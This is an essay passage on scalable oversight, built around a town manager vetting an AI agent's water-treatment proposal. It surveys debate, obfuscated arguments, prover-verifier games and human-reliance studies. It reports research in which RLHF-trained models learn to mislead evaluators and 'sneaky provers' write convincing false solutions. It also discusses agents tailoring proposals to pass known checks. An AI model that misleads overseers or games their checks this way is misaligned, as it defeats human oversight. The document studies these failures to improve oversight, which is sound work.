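A yes from such a verifier has a likelihood ratio of at least c/s. For ten rounds of Freivalds's test, c is 1 and s is at most 1/1,024, so the ratio is at least 1,024. For approvals by the testers who reviewed commands for Anthropic, the ratio was at most 1.16. Soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest, so the verifier needs no record of the prover's past behavior.

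Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, recall two results about how powerful such checks can be. First, a verifier with modest computing power can check the results of some calculations that might take exponentially long. Second, if a solution is reasonably easy to check, its author can rewrite it so that a verifier can test it meaningfully by reading only three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads any error through the whole text, much as each random column in Freivalds's test draws on every part of the table.

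Nobody has rewritten the waterworks agent's 400 pages in this way. Suppose they contain 100 claims, one of them false, and the manager checks five at random. She misses the false claim 95 percent of the time. If she approves whenever all five claims prove true, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. To reduce her chance of missing the false claim to 5 percent, she would have to check 95 claims.

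Random checks work better against widespread carelessness. If ten of the 100 claims were false, five random checks would miss all of them only 58 percent of the time. But a single false claim about lead can ruin the proposal, and she would catch it every time if she chose that claim as one of her five checks.

### A listener who can check one fact

The agent knows the proposal best, so the manager might let it guide which claims she checks. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies when this helps. In its model, a speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is and can lie freely, while the listener can check only one fact. For example, a job applicant describes his performance in two earlier jobs, and the hiring manager has time to interview only one of his former employers.

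Suppose the switch to chloramine has two scores between 0 and 1, one for how little lead the pipes release and one for how easily the town can go back. All combinations are equally likely, and the switch is worthwhile if the scores add up to at least 1. The agent knows both scores, and the manager can have only one checked. If she ignores what the agent tells her, she can do no better than check the lead score and approve if it is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

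She does better by announcing that she will approve if the agent names a score of at least 2/3 and the check confirms it. She is wrong only a sixth of the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule beats this. She can make three kinds of mistake, each with a probability of 1/18. She may wrongly approve a proposal with an excellent lead score and a very poor score for going back, wrongly approve one with the reverse, or wrongly reject one whose scores are both decent but below 2/3. The rule works because the agent knows where the proposal is strongest and has a reason to show her. She can ignore everything it says about the other score.

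*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with a similar game. When speakers chose which score to reveal, they usually revealed the stronger one and exaggerated the weaker. Listeners did about as well as when they chose the score themselves, but in both versions they did worse than the best rule allows. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows that in theory, too, the listener need not lose by letting the speaker choose.

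However, decisive claims can't make up for each other as these scores can. If the corrosion claim is false, the manager should reject the proposal even if the rollback is excellent. Suppose three cases are equally likely: both claims are true, only the corrosion claim is false, or only the rollback claim is false. If the agent chooses the one claim the manager checks, it will choose a true one, and she will wrongly approve in two of the three cases. If she chooses at random, she catches each bad proposal half the time and wrongly approves a third of the time overall.

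Glazer and Rubinstein show that no rule with a single check can do better here. Each bad proposal can be presented as the good one, and one check can expose only one of them. She would also be wrong a third of the time if she refused everything, so a single check doesn't help her. She has to check both claims, and more generally every decisive claim, which is practical only if there are few.

### An opponent who points to the weakest step

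A long argument may contain too many decisive claims for anyone to check. The manager could then have an opponent look for any false ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, with each rewarded only for winning. They mainly want to use these debates to train AI systems, but a town could also hold one before a decision. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

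Their clearest example is a debate between Alice and Bob about how many primes are below 100. Alice claims there are 26, when there are 25. Bob asks her how many are below 50 and how many are 50 or above. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers must be too high. Bob points to a half that is wrong, Alice has to divide it again, and after about seven divisions they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the correct counts, Bob would have had no error to point to. For a range of a billion numbers, the same method takes about 30 divisions.

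Debates about everyday matters would also follow a single line of argument. If Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob might answer that an express service takes two weeks. Neither lists every merit of both places. The judge relies on each debater to raise the most damaging objection to the other's case.

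In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a wrong step. For a calculation with about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it. If she checked 23 steps at random, she would almost certainly miss a single error.

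A debate might reduce a long technical question to a short factual one for someone approving an agent's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI proposes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI cites a software library's documentation in its defense, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of that library. A person can settle this by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

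But the person must be able to see the deciding fact herself. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. If the waterworks agent keeps the only copy of the corrosion data, an opponent can accuse it of misreporting the data, but the manager can't tell who is right.

### A written list

The town could also write down the decisive claims before anyone argues about them. Operators of railways and nuclear plants do something similar in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the switch to chloramine, the list might begin like this.

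| Decisive claim | What would show that it is false | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The test measured the lead released by the town's oldest pipes | The test record lists newer pipes, or measures only how fast the metal thins | The laboratory |
| The plant can return to chlorine within 48 hours | A rehearsal takes longer | The plant's operators |
| Lead would fall again after the return | Sample pipes go on releasing lead once they are back on chlorine | An outside engineer |
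| The town would notice a rise in lead within a month | The sampling plan leaves longer gaps | The laboratory |

The manager can't run most of these checks herself, but she can understand each claim and why she would refuse if it were false. The list also splits the agent's claim about the 48-hour rollback into one about the chemical and one about the lead.

### When nobody can find the false step

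Debate and written lists both work best when a bad argument contains a false claim that someone can point to. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often avoid making a false claim that the opponent can identify. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is in a long chain of plausible steps.

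They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false. But if the honest debater could reliably say which, he could find the factors, which is far too hard. Dividing the claims further doesn't help, because he faces the same problem each time.

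Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding the factors is much harder than showing that they exist. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments on those questions were also long and complicated, and an error in any one of their many steps could invalidate them.

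The judge's difficulty is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The argument then holds only 37 percent of the time, but a judge who checks any single step will nearly always find it sound. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it fails only when many steps are wrong. The manager would have the same 95 percent chance of missing the error in a 400-page analysis that fails if one step in 100 is wrong.

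### What the repaired versions assume

Two later forms of debate are meant to address this problem, and both need further assumptions. In *doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the first debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent picks one step and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than solving the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

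This prevents obfuscation because every step is written in a form the debaters can evaluate. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI model may learn shortcuts that solve a problem quickly, while an argument in steps people can judge would be too long to write out. Human experts have the same difficulty. An engineer who has examined thousands of pipes may be rightly confident about the next one without being able to write an argument that a waterworks manager could check line by line.

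The 2025 paper describes *prover-estimator debate*, in which Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the error. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off it is.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90 percent chance of being true and that the conclusion, which needs all ten, is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again among ten smaller claims, he will be off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from her false conclusion, even though Bob never found the error.

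Bob can also defeat some honest arguments. The method guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only modest doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority still favors it even when up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. An argument that needs every one of its 100 steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, there is only a 1 percent doubt about each step, but the conclusion is certainly false. The method rejects such arguments even when they are correct. For a town's water supply, rejecting a good proposal is better than accepting a bad one, but the town would sometimes turn down a good proposal because nobody could find a more stable argument for it.

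Stability was hard to define correctly. A faulty definition caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it. The paper also allows Bob computing power that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can't offer many at once.

Both methods also depend on the person who makes the final judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that the classic theorems about interactive proofs cover only tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and fail once a calculation may consult a "black box" such as human judgment. Competition between two provers makes up for this, but their model treats the human answer as the standard of correctness. The model allows for answers that vary at random, but if people consistently get a certain kind of question wrong, the debater who agrees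 with them will win.

The manager can reliably say whether the test used pipes from the oldest part of town, but not whether the scale in those pipes will stay stable. The question of whether a small risk of lead is worth taking has no correct answer for a debate to reveal.

### Proofs that software has checked

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all these conditions. People or AI models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, precisely enough for software to check every step. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-written refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, each with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver has to say whether any combination of on/off switch positions meets a long list of requirements, each involving three switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts,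 and according to the hypothesis, no method could do very much better.

Both companies' models found a method that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) rules out. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". People can accept such a result without following the proof, because Lean's checker verifies every step.

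But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem written in the file. Someone still has to read that theorem and check whether it is the one people care about. The method in OpenAI's Lean file is slightly slower than the one in its paper. The slower method also refutes the hypothesis, so the difference doesn't matter here, but the checker could not have established that. Anthropic kept the file that states its theorem short so that people could compare it with the paper, but when the company released the file, only AI models had made that comparison. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

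Reading the statement takes far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release in which a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But reading a formal statement still takes expertise. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence used its AI system to translate an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean. Two mathematicians read the result, and *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that it proved only that the counterexample works if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. Mathematicians already knew that theorem, so the condition was harmless.

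A waterworks agent's proof would have conditions too. Software might confirm that lead will stay below 15 parts per billion if the laboratory's measurements are accurate and all the pipes resemble the ones tested. The manager could then ignore the derivation, but she would have to notice both conditions and have someone check the measurements and the buried pipes.

Some mathematicians object that even a correct and properly stated result is not what they are after. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026). Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it usually took new ideas, which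 mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The measure may stop working if AI companies treat solved problems as a score to maximize.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

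The town needs a sound decision about its water, not a better theory of corrosion, so a checked result can be enough for the manager without the understanding that the medalists want. Their worry about proxies still applies, because checked claims are only a proxy for a good proposal. An agent that earns approval by passing a fixed set of checks may get better at passing them without making better proposals.

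### Whether checked claims are enough

There is a strong case that the manager can authorize the switch based on checked claims. She understands the choice between fewer by-products and less lead. She knows which claims would make her refuse if they were false, and people with no stake in the proposal have confirmed them. If nothing else in the 400 pages could change her answer, she doesn't need to understand the rest or trust the agent about it. She would have refused if the pipes had failed the test, so her approval depends on the merits of the proposal, and she reached it by weighing reasons she understood.

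The argument has two gaps. It assumes that the list of decisive claims is complete, and it doesn't say who drew the list up.

An incomplete list of claims limits how much her approval can reveal, however careful the checks are. Suppose the list covers the flaws in 80 percent of bad proposals, every check is perfect, and she approves whenever all the claims pass. She then approves every good proposal and 20 percent of the bad ones, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 5. If a longer list covered the flaws in 95 percent of bad proposals, the ratio would be 20.

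True claims can also mislead in combination. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, an honest debater who had to attack a single claim could not object to the impression that several true claims created together. They let the debaters also argue about which answer all the claims supported. At the waterworks, "the pipes passed the test" and "the plant can return to chlorine within 48 hours" may both be true and still mislead the manager into thinking the town could undo any harm in two days. The manager should ask an engineer whether each claim is true and whether the claims together justify the switch.

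Checking the items on a list can't prove that the list is complete, but an omission is often easy to recognize once someone names it. If an engineer points out that nobody tested water that had stood in a school's pipes all summer, the manager can see at once that this matters. The town could pay an outside engineer, or a rival AI system, for each important omission they find. It could also test them by secretly removing a claim it knows to be decisive. If they usually notice such removals, their failure to find anything else is some evidence that the list is complete.

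If the agent draws up the list, it can choose claims it knows will pass. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, both sides know from the start which facts count, so the model doesn't justify letting the speaker decide that too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. According to Robert Caro's biography, legislators voted for those laws without realizing that a few key phrases gave Moses enormous power. If Moses had also told them which clauses to read, he would presumably have left out the ones containing those phrases.

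The laboratory, the operators and an outside engineer could draw up the list from what went wrong in other towns. If they do this before the agent submits its analysis, they would be less likely to adopt its view of what matters. But if the agent sees the list, it can tailor its proposal to pass. The town could therefore publish most of the list, so that the agent knows what evidence to bring, and hold back a few checks until the proposal arrives, just as Freivalds's checker keeps r secret until she has C.

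## Experiments on answers made to be checked

Holding back a few checks stops the agent from tailoring its proposal to them, but doesn't make the proposal easier to check. To make it easier, the agent's developers could change what they reward during training. The two obvious things to reward are human approval and correctness, but experiments from 2024 found a problem with each.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines human approval of models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. With an imperfect reward of this kind, models learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers then rewarded only correct answers to questions and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model had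 no incentive to explain its answers well, and unconvincing explanations led evaluators to choose "unsure".

Two months earlier, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had reported a similar problem with training for correctness in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a model at OpenAI on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

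So a waterworks agent trained to win approval might talk the manager into a bad switch, while one trained only to be correct might propose a good switch in a form that even her engineer can't check.

### Training against a weaker verifier

A *prover-verifier game* rewards a model for work that is both correct and checkable. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, using two neural networks as the prover and verifier in an interactive proof. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. Their goals therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

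The order of moves matters. The game works as intended when the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the problem and the prover then responds to that rule. The verifier then needs a rule that true claims can pass and false ones can't, even when the prover knows the rule. If the prover has to settle on its strategy first, the verifier can learn to use any information in its messages, including signs that the answer is no, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule, it can choose "always yes" or "always no" to suit that problem and ignore the prover.

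In one test, the verifier had to determine whether a small picture contained a plus sign of a certain color, but it could see only part of the picture. The prover learned to send it the location of the plus. When there was no such plus, the prover sent the location of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejected it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. They found almost none, but they could always fool a verifier trained with a prover that was always helpful. The tasks were toy problems, and no people checked the answers.

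Kirchner and colleagues brought the game to language models and to human checkers. Their verifier was a small model with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers collected right and wrong solutions to math problems with known answers.
2. They trained the verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. They trained the prover in two roles, which it took on according to its instructions. As the *helpful prover*, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. As the *sneaky prover*, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
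4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and started again.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore tended to fail in the next. An early sneaky solution was a rambling discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". Two rounds later, another calculated the cost of painting an apartment in careful steps but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which added an unneeded gallon of paint to the cost.

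The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions became hard to read.

To test whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors a mixture of right and wrong solutions, again with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the model before any of this training, although the prover now solved many more problems. Learning to write for a small model had made the prover's solutions clearer to people too, even though nobody had trained it on human judgments of clarity.

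However, the wrong solutions in this experiment were mostly honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberately misleading ones comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. As an unwelcome by-product of the method, the model that learns to write checkable solutions also learns to write convincing false ones when instructed to.

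### The legibility tax

The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone.

A tax of that size is hard for a reviewer to make up. If she accepts all of the less legible model's answers without checking them, 80 percent of those she accepts are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The legible model's answers are right 60 percent of the time, or 1.5 to 1. To reach 4 to 1 by checking them, she would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, and she would then only match the accuracy she could get from the other model with no checking.

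Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep its answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones, and the verifier trains on the output of both translators.

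On 1,024 test problems, the solver was correct on 57.0 percent, the translated solutions on 56.9 percent, and a prover trained in the ordinary game on 22.3 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee say this might also have lowered its accuracy. Their models were small and several years old.

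The paper didn't test the translations on people. It reports that the solutions became shorter and more structured, which is promising but doesn't show that anyone would catch more errors. A translation also need not reflect how the solver found its answer. That doesn't matter to someone who can check every step, but it would mislead anyone who took the translation as evidence of the solver's actual reasoning.

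At the waterworks, one model could work out the best disinfectant and another could turn its analysis into claims for the laboratory and the operators to check. But Kim and Lee's training, like Kirchner and colleagues', needs thousands of problems with known answers. Nobody has thousands of disinfectant changes with known results to train on, so the town would have to hope that training on arithmetic problems also works for questions about corrosion.

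### When explanations help

Most proposals already come with an explanation, and a bad explanation might help people spot a bad proposal. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions), so that each could correct the other. Groups of about 100 people saw either the AI's answer and its confidence, or those plus an explanation, such as highlighted phrases or a short argument.

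People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89 percent without explanations and 88 percent with highlights supporting the AI's answer. The explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

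In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but they reduced it in harder ones, where checking the AI's explanation saved much more work. People accepted even fewer wrong answers when the explanations were simpler or correct answers earned more money.

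*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't allow such a check, because it shows only how the AI reached its answer. Of the 29 experiments in the paper's table, explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone in five, the same five in which the explanation made verification possible.

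This fits the evidence well, although Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known. Verification can also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but hitting a wall on one path doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, a failed corrosion test would show that this proposal is unsafe, but not that every switch to chloramine would be.

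### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose, and many now add links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing a model's answer to each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The last column below can be derived from the other two.

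| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

A ratio below 1 means that agreement was evidence *against* the answer. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Only sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, but even with sources, people's agreement provided almost no evidence that an answer was right.

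The main reason seems to be that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. The ratio was about 1.30 when people opened links and 0.99 when they had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, and the links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, which an agent choosing its own sources might not provide.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still accepted 69.7 percent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences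 between the questions may account for some of the gap.

### Showing the evidence instead of a verdict

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to an overseer's work because they asked people to check what an agent had done. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 records of agents using the web and found that only about a quarter of the steps were relevant to the final answer. The rest included failed attempts and scrolling. Their software picks out the web pages that matter and opens them as the agent left them, with its searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. A user might then notice that the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the search on the spot.

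Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with this software and half with a list of links. Everyone could also read the full record. They took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the software, compared with 168 with the links, and reported less effort. Accuracy rose from 75.0 to 82.1 percent, which is four more correct answers out of 56 and could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. In a separate test, the software missed about one in seven of the relevant pages, so someone who reads only the pages it selects will sometimes miss the one with the error.

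*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 employees. In the first, people worked with an agent that listed and summarized its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The second study compared different summaries. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. With the flowchart, they often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

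The third study tested a screen built around such a list, with each item linked to the evidence for it. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new screen and 72.9 percent with the old one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen. Accuracy improved only because people rejected two right answers with the old screen and none with the new one.

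People who missed an error were also more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. For a waterworks manager, this matters more than the 41 seconds saved. If she doubts a bad proposal, she may still call an engineer before the switch, but a list of green check marks could remove her doubts without fixing the error. The marks in this study followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly classified as met got a green check mark.

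### Human judges of debates

A debate gives the reviewer an opponent's objections as well as the agent's case. Kirchner and colleagues summarize three earlier experiments with human judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not help judges who had little time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models trained only to be persuasive could help non-expert judges. This result is more hopeful than the one for models trained on approval alone, perhaps because in a debate an opponent has a reason to expose a persuasive falsehood.

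But these experiments mostly used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debater could settle a dispute with a quotation, which the software confirmed was in the text. The waterworks manager, by contrast, can read all 400 pages and still not know what they mean. Quotations would help her if the agent had misreported the laboratory's result, but not if it had misunderstood the chemistry.

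### How much the checks improved approval

The experiments measured different things, but four of them allow a rough comparison of how much more informative approval was when people had the best material for checking. The last row comes from Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens.

| Experiment | What people checked | What the researchers added | Likelihood ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
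| Kim and colleagues | Hard factual questions | Links to sources | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | An agent's finished research | Requirements and assumptions, linked to evidence | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | An agent's finished web tasks | The pages the answer depended on | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | An agent's requests to act | The user's instructions and the consequences of the action | 1.7 | 3.6 |

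The figures for Zhang and colleagues assume that everyone who failed to correct a wrong answer had accepted it. The middle two rows are based on only a few dozen judgments each, so neither improvement is reliable. There is stronger evidence that sources help a little and that people approve fewer harmful requests when they can compare those requests with their own instructions. In both cases, people could compare the agent's account with something outside it, which explanations alone usually didn't allow.

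When nine in ten proposals are good, even the best of these ratios leaves about one bad proposal in every 33 approved. That might be acceptable for pump schedules, but it is about three times the 1 percent limit worked out earlier for a switch that could put lead in the water.

Most of these tasks also differ greatly from the waterworks case. With enough time, participants could have solved the mazes, priced the aquarium passes or done the arithmetic themselves, so the checks mainly saved them effort. The manager needs checks that make up for knowledge she lacks. Each question had a known answer, and a mistake cost participants at most a small bonus. Only the approval screens concerned actions that had not yet happened, and the unsafe requests there broke an instruction the user had already given, which is easier to recognize than a flaw in corrosion chemistry.

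A closer test would give plant managers real proposals from other towns, including some that went as badly as Washington's, with the names changed and the outcomes withheld. One group would get the agent's analysis and another a short list of claims with laboratory results. The researchers could then count how often each group approved switches that had done harm and rejected switches that had gone well.

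## Checkable facts and value trade-offs

Such a test could show how well managers spot a switch that will do harm, but not how they should weigh lead against by-products, because the researchers would have no correct answer to score that against. A common proposal is therefore for the agent to establish the facts and their probabilities and for the human to decide what matters more. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar division as the usual assumption about experts who work with agents, in which the agent writes the code, runs the numbers and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

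The proposal assumes that facts and values can be separated, and that only a human can settle the values. Philosophers dispute both.

### Probabilities from the agent, weights from the manager

Decision theory makes this division exact. To find the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome (its *utility*) by its probability and adds up the results. Probabilities and utilities are separate inputs, so one party can supply the probabilities and another the utilities.

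Suppose the waterworks agent estimates that the switch to chloramine would prevent one case of cancer in the town over the next 20 years. It also estimates a 5 percent chance that lead will rise in 40 homes for a year, which is two homes on average. The manager supplies a single number, w, for how bad a year of raised lead in one home is compared with one case of cancer. Counted in cases of cancer, the switch is worth

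1 − 0.05 × 40 × w = 1 − 2w

She should approve the switch if w is below 0.5 and refuse it if w is above 0.5. If she thinks ten such homes are as bad as one case of cancer, w is 0.1 and the switch is worth 0.8. If she thinks one home is as bad as one case, w is 1 and the switch is worth −1.

She only needs to know whether her w is above or below 0.5, and she can think about that without knowing any chemistry. The agent can calculate this threshold without knowing her values.

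The agent still has a lot of influence over the result. If the chance of a lead problem is 10 percent instead of 5, the choice flips at a w of 0.25. The agent's list of options matters too. Suppose adding orthophosphate from the first day would cut the chance of a lead problem to 1 percent, and she counts its cost as equal to a tenth of a case of cancer. That option is worth 0.9 − 0.4w. A manager with a w of 1 should refuse the plain switch but accept this one, which is worth 0.5 to her. If the agent never mentions orthophosphate, she can have the right probabilities and know her own values and still miss the best decision.

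### Accepting a claim

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that experts cannot leave all the values to someone else:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

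It takes stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

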